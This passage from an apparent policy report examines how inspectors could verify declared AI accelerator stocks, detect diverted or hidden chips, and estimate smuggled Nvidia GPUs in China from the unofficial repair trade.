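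A missing accelerator in the sample doesn't prove diversion. Before the operator corrected its 250 late entries, a sample of 1,604 would on average have included about four accelerators that had left legitimately and two of those missing without explanation. Inspectors would have had to trace all six. The IAEA provides for a follow-up sample when the first one reveals a problem, and this would help show whether the loss was limited to a few accelerators.

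### Sampling the world's stock

Baker used almost the same formula to estimate the work involved in checking a worldwide stock of 2.5 billion AI chips, a deliberately high figure. Baker assumed that a serious violation would require between 10,000 and 100,000 chips for a year and that inspectors wanted a 90% chance of detecting it. They would need to check between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year:

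100,000 missing: ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 100,000 ÷ 2,500,000,000) ≈ 58,000

10,000 missing: ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 10,000 ÷ 2,500,000,000) ≈ 580,000

For comparison, Baker estimates that nuclear inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year during inventories and verify 25,000 seals. The upper estimate for chips is about three and a half times the nuclear workload.

In a stock of 20.2 million chips, the number Epoch AI counted, inspectors would need about 4,650 checks to have the same chance of detecting 10,000 missing chips, but about 310,000 to detect 150. Worldwide sampling is therefore a reasonable way to look for a large diversion, but reconciling each operator's books is an easier way to find a loss of 150.

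Shavit proposes that accelerators occasionally save a record of the model they are training, so that inspectors can check whether an accelerator has taken part in a forbidden run. The number of checks depends on the size of the run that inspectors want to catch. For an owner of 100,000 H100s, about 770 checks a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of roughly 10²⁵ operations. Catching a run the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10²³ operations, would require 24,300 checks because it could use far fewer accelerators.

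Shavit also estimated that monitoring ten million chips worldwide for training runs of about 10²⁵ operations would take 232,000 checks a year, assuming each chip is three times as fast as an H100. That would require about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

### Looking for accelerators that are not on the list

A random sample from the list can never include an accelerator that isn't on it. If the example operator also had 1,000 undeclared H100s, inspectors could check all 105,250 entries without finding any of those H100s.

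Inspectors can find some of them by working in the other direction, choosing accelerators in the server rooms and looking for their entries. If the 1,000 were in the same racks as 105,100 declared H100s, 250 random choices would have a 91% chance of including at least one:

1 − (1 − 1,000 ÷ 106,100)^250 = 0.91

Inspectors can't find hidden accelerators by counting chips if the operator keeps them in a room the inspectors don't enter. Baker therefore proposes that inspectors compare the building with its declared layout, look for chips in areas that supposedly contain none, and use cameras or satellites to detect secret construction. Inspectors would also watch the exits and examine anything taken out of a room they hadn't yet inspected, so that the operator couldn't move hidden accelerators ahead of them.

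Even these checks would miss accelerators kept in a different building. To find them, the verifier would have to rely on factory and sales records, monitoring of equipment purchases, intelligence or whistleblowers. A small unexplained gap at a declared site therefore doesn't show that the operator's total holdings are close to what it declares.

### Telling late paperwork from diversion

Late entries and diversion can produce the same gap, so the verifier has to look at how the errors arose.

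| Pattern | Possible honest cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Most missing accelerators are one type | Nobody recorded a particular shipment | Shipping papers for that type |
| "Sent for repair" entries never close | The depot is slow to confirm arrivals | The depot's list and carriers' receipts |
| Failures are far above the norm | A manufacturing defect | Recall notices and the failed modules |
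| Many entries appear just before an inspection | Staff are catching up on paperwork | Whether receipts match the reported dates |

To interpret these patterns, the verifier needs to know what is normal for the operator. If a tenth of a fleet is a newer model and clerical errors occur at random, about 15 of 150 missing accelerators should be that model. If 100 are that model, either one large shipment went unrecorded or someone picked out the newer, more valuable chips.

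The example operator sent 5,000 accelerators to the maker during the year. If every repair entry closed within 30 days, about 410 would be open at any time. If inspectors found 800 open entries, many would probably be overdue, and the verifier should ask where those accelerators were. The maker's warranty records would help locate them.

The operator returned 5,000 failed accelerators and has another 1,000 in storage, so about 6% of its 100,000 installed H100s failed during the year. That rate isn't alarming, because it is only slightly above the 1% to 5% estimated earlier for permanent replacements, and some of the stored units may be repairable. But the inspectors should ask to see all 1,000 stored units and test some of them. If a few dozen worked, the operator might be using false failure reports to prepare accelerators for a secret sale.

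The ledger's 33,100 entries average about 640 a week. If the operator reported 3,000 in the week before an inspection, the verifier should compare the date of each event with the date it was reported. An honest operator that had fallen behind on reporting should be able to produce receipts from the time of each event. Baker recommends that inspections often come at random times and with little notice, which would leave less opportunity to invent entries or documents.

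Short notice also makes it harder to prepare a false display. The ways to conceal a diversion listed by the IAEA include borrowing material from another site and replacing missing items with dummies. An operator could do both with accelerators, although comparing die identifiers across sites would expose borrowed accelerators.

False records can conceal a diversion completely. If the operator secretly sold 150 H100s and reported them as destroyed, the book stock would fall by 150 and there would be no gap to investigate. There would also be no gap if it bought 12,000 H100s, recorded only 11,850 and sent the other 150 to a secret site. The IAEA warns of both overstated departures and understated arrivals.

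Inspectors should therefore sample the year's departures as well as the accelerators still on the list. The corrected ledger has 15,550 departures. If 150 were false, checking 237 departures at random with the recipients or against destruction records would have a 90% chance of finding at least one false entry. Sellers' records could reveal purchases the operator left out. A recipient or seller might have agreed to lie, so inspectors should also compare some entries with records from the carrier or the maker.

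## Unofficial repair of smuggled Nvidia accelerators in China

Owners of accelerators smuggled into China can't return them to Nvidia when they fail, so independent workshops repair them. The main public evidence of this trade is a July 2025 Reuters investigation, which BNN Bloomberg carried as *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*. Two repair firms in Shenzhen told Reuters that about a dozen companies offered the service. Both firms mostly repaired H100s, which the United States barred from China before their launch, along with A100s and other models.

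The larger firm's owners had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years. They began repairing AI accelerators in late 2024 and soon had enough orders to set up a separate company, which repairs up to 500 a month. It charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per accelerator. Its social media advertising shows a test room for 256 servers that imitates the conditions in a customer's data centre. The smaller firm moved from renting out GPUs to repairing them in 2025. It claims it can repair up to 200 a month and charges about 10% of the GPU's original price.

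Nvidia can't legally repair or replace restricted products in China. A spokesperson told Reuters that only Nvidia and its authorised partners could provide the support customers need, and that using restricted products without it was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The workshops' customers evidently find it economical to use them anyway. In mid-2025 a server with eight H20s, a weaker model that Nvidia designed for China, probably cost more than 1 million yuan, or more than 125,000 yuan per GPU. That is over six times the larger firm's highest repair fee.

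### Which faults the workshops can fix

The workshops test software, repair fans, and diagnose and fix faults in circuit boards and memory. Tom's Hardware's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs* suggests they can probably also replace small power components, fix damaged connector pins and resolder GPU packages. A cracked die cannot be repaired, nor can a GPU whose interposer, the layer connecting the die to its memory, has separated.

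Ensei's *Datacenter GPU Repair*, an undated advertisement, offers to fix a failed H100 or H200 for $2,000 to $8,000, if necessary by the more difficult method of replacing a single stack of the memory inside the GPU package. Ensei is registered in Hong Kong, does its repairs in Japan and buys parts in China. The advertisement gives no independent proof that Ensei can replace a stack outside a packaging plant. According to IBTimes UK's *Smugglers Reportedly Pair $4,000 AI Memory With Cheap Server Chips*, workshops in China remove memory stacks from other packages by heating them, which can crack the stacks. Attaching a new stack so that it works is presumably harder. If small workshops can do it, an H100 with failed memory could keep its original die, and its entry in a register would stay valid.

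No known public account describes a Chinese workshop repairing Blackwell GPUs. The United States still bars these GPUs from China, according to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026). Ensei turns away B200s because they are still under Nvidia's warranty, but owners of smuggled ones can't use that warranty. Industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair. B200s began shipping in larger quantities in 2025, so many of the smuggled ones should need their first repair between 2027 and 2030.

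Owners of smuggled accelerators will have good reason to pay for repairs. In November 2026, *黄仁勋归期悬而未决，买GPU的人已经不敢下单*, an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, put the price of an eight-GPU B300 server above 22 million yuan, or more than 2.75 million yuan per GPU.

Prosecutors have so far pursued exporters, and there is no known case against a repair shop. US authorities arrested Greg Lui at the start of October 2026 and accused him of smuggling servers containing $300 million worth of AI chips, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. In Taiwan, nine people face charges over 130 B300 servers, 74 of which reached China. Buying, selling and repairing restricted GPUs is legal in China, so American prosecutors would probably need some other link to US law, such as illegally exported spare parts.

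### How repairs affect a declaration system

Unofficial repairs would slow the decline of a hidden fleet. Suppose a country has 100,000 undeclared H100s and 9% of them break down each year. If nobody repaired or added any, about 62,000 would still work after five years (0.91⁵). If workshops repaired 60% of the failures, the share that Nvidia can reportedly salvage, about 83,000 would still work (0.964⁵). A verifier therefore can't count on a hidden stock wearing out just because it lacks warranty service.

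Workshops can also revive accelerators that a declared owner has written off. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), based on a reporting trip through Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan, describes repairers who salvage silicon from the dead boards of banned GPUs. Some rebuild the cards with more memory than any version Nvidia sells, so a declaration that gave only the model would understate the card's memory. The reporters also spoke to a buyer in the United States who stripped graphics cards and shipped only the GPUs to Chinese companies. A register that tracked cards by board number could still show those GPUs as being in the United States.

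Ensei encourages customers who have already ordered a replacement to repair the failed unit too, and to keep it as a spare or sell it. An operator that had reported the failed unit as scrapped would then have one more working accelerator than it declared. Ensei will also send an engineer to the customer's data centre, and a repair there would leave no shipping record for a verifier to find. Keeping failed units on the register would prevent this undercount, but only for declared accelerators.

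### Estimating hidden stock from the number of repairs

If twelve firms each repaired 200 to 500 accelerators a month, they would repair 28,800 to 72,000 a year. TechRadar's *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips* appears to use the same multiplication. Dividing the number of repairs by the share of accelerators that need repair each year gives an estimate of the stock:

stock = repairs per year ÷ annual repair rate

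| Annual repair rate | Stock implied by 28,800 repairs | Stock implied by 72,000 repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,880,000 | 7,200,000 |
| 5% | 576,000 | 1,440,000 |
| 9% | 320,000 | 800,000 |
| 20% | 144,000 | 360,000 |
| 50% | 57,600 | 144,000 |

The 9% rate is the Llama 3 interruption rate, and the 20% rate allows for older accelerators under heavier use. Neither comes from data on Chinese fleets. Industry sources told Reuters that some H100s and A100s in China had run around the clock for years and were failing more often. If each GPU needs a repair every two to five years, 20% to 50% of the stock would need one each year. The 1% to 5% estimated earlier for permanent replacements is also plausible, because the workshops handle many faults for which Nvidia would replace the module elsewhere. These rates range from 1% to 50%, so the choice of rate alone can change the estimated number of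 repairs fiftyfold.

The number of repairs is not much more reliable. The estimate that a dozen firms do this work comes from two of them, and both gave the most they could repair in a month, which may be well above their average. If the other ten firms each repaired 50 accelerators a month, the total for all twelve would be 14,400 a year, half the lower figure in the table. Demand in 2025 may also have included a backlog of accelerators that had failed before the workshops opened.

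Some accelerators probably go back for repair more than once. Ensei evidently expects some repairs to fail, since its 90-day warranty covers faults that return. If a quarter of the jobs were repeats, 72,000 repairs would involve only 54,000 different accelerators.

Other repaired chips may have entered China legally. Nvidia sold A100s there for more than two years before the ban of September 2022, and it can't service those now either. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that about a million Nvidia GPUs still reached China legally in 2024, mostly models weakened to comply with US rules. But smuggled chips must account for much of the repair work, because both firms say they mainly repair H100s.

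Some failed modules may never reach a workshop, which would bias the estimate downward. Large owners may employ their own technicians or use dead modules for parts, and small owners may discard them.

The Reuters findings are better evidence for a minimum number of smuggled accelerators in use. If the two firms worked at half their claimed maximum and a quarter of the jobs were repeats, they would repair about 3,150 different accelerators a year (700 × 12 × 0.5 × 0.75). More than half of these would be H100s, so at least several thousand smuggled H100s are probably in use.

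### Published estimates of smuggled chips

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) estimates that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It models smuggling through shell companies and cloud providers, using known cases as a guide.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 466,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% interval from 211,000 to 1,086,000. The estimate combines two methods. One starts with alleged smuggling cases involving about 157,000 chips and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell. For estimating repair work, the chip count is more useful than Epoch AI's main figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents,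 because repairing a B200 is one job even though the chip counts as more than one H100-equivalent.

The research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate is much higher, at more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia hardware that has reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to 1.5 million GPUs if all were B200s, or 2.14 million if all were H200s, so the headline's "up to" is misleading. Both figures assume that the 1.5 gigawatts covers only the GPUs. If it covers whole servers at 10 kilowatts each, the total would be about 1.2 million.

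| Source | Period | Chips smuggled into China |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 (10,000 to several hundred thousand) |
| Epoch AI, combining CNAS and ChinaTalk figures | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1,012,000) |
| Epoch AI, its own model | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1,086,000) |
| US officials, as reported by Engadget | Up to October 2026 | More than 115,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, converted by Tom's Hardware | Up to November 2026 | 1.5 million to 2.1 million |

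The workshops described their business in mid-2025, so Epoch AI's total for the end of that year is too late to compare directly. Adding its estimate for 2024 to half its estimate for 2025 gives roughly 309,000 (169,000 + 140,000). This is close to the 320,000 implied by the lower repair volume and a 9% rate, but the match is weak evidence because a different rate would have produced a figure several times larger or smaller.

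The published estimates are also not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Epoch AI based part of its model on the CNAS work, and ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, started from the CNAS figure for 2024. An error in the CNAS work could therefore affect all three estimates.

New information about individual cases could move the estimates in either direction. Epoch AI's list of alleged cases includes 50,000 chips, nearly a third of the total, that Nvidia could not find when it audited Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips after visiting more warehouses. Epoch AI had allowed for the possibility that none of the 50,000 went to China. But Grunewald also cites a report that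 a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, some of which may have been among Megaspeed's purchases. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

Nvidia considers the smuggling insignificant. In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, a spokesperson puts diversion in recent court cases at less than half of one percent and says tens of millions of GPUs are in use in approved countries. Half a percent of 20 million GPUs would be 100,000, and court cases cover only detected smuggling.

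### What a verifier could look for

The workshops are easiest to find through their advertising, since they need customers, but advertisements are much less useful for counting accelerators. CNAS researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. Together the listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but the researchers called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers could be advertising the same chips, and a workshop with a few large customers might not advertise at all.

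Purchases of spare parts alone would reveal little about unofficial repair, because gaming cards use many of the same small components and repairers can take others from dead boards. Memory stacks are more distinctive, but IBTimes UK reports that they now sell for about $4,000 each, and companies that make new AI chips want them too.

Soldering and X-ray equipment is equally common in ordinary electronics repair. A large test room is easier to notice because of its power supply. At 10 kilowatts per server, the room in the larger firm's advertising would need about 2.6 megawatts when full. The room also seems far bigger than the work requires. If the firm tested 500 accelerators a month for three days each, about 50 would be running at a time, which would take seven servers. The advertising may exaggerate, or the firm may use the room for something else.

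A verifier should therefore treat such a room as a data centre. With eight accelerators in each server, the room could hold 2,048 H100s, which could reach the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about six days. But inspecting large rooms would miss repairers who work at customers' sites, because they need no test room.

Other traces could reveal hidden accelerators whether or not anyone had repaired them:

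| Trace | What investigators have found | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software left open to the internet | The security firm Lava found 32 B300s in China Telecom's network | Protected systems, and the GPUs' physical location |
| Public tenders | The research group C4ADS found 56 chips over about seven months | Private purchases and contracts that don't name the chips |
| Customs records | China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports | Goods that smugglers describe falsely in both countries |

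Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes the tenders, and the customs figures come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion difference would buy 8,000 eight-GPU servers at $400,000 each, which would hold 64,000 accelerators. Part of the difference could have an innocent explanation, such as the two countries recording goods in transit differently.

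The workshops could provide much better evidence by reading the die identifier of every accelerator they repair. A verifier could then remove repeat repairs from the count and look up who last declared each die. China would probably have to require this, because the firms that spoke to Reuters feared attracting attention from either government.

Without China's help, a verifier could buy some repaired H100s through intermediaries and check their dies against factory and sales records. Even a few matches could identify exporters or distributors whose accelerators were smuggled. But most repaired accelerators presumably return to the customers who sent them, so the verifier could buy only the small share offered for sale.
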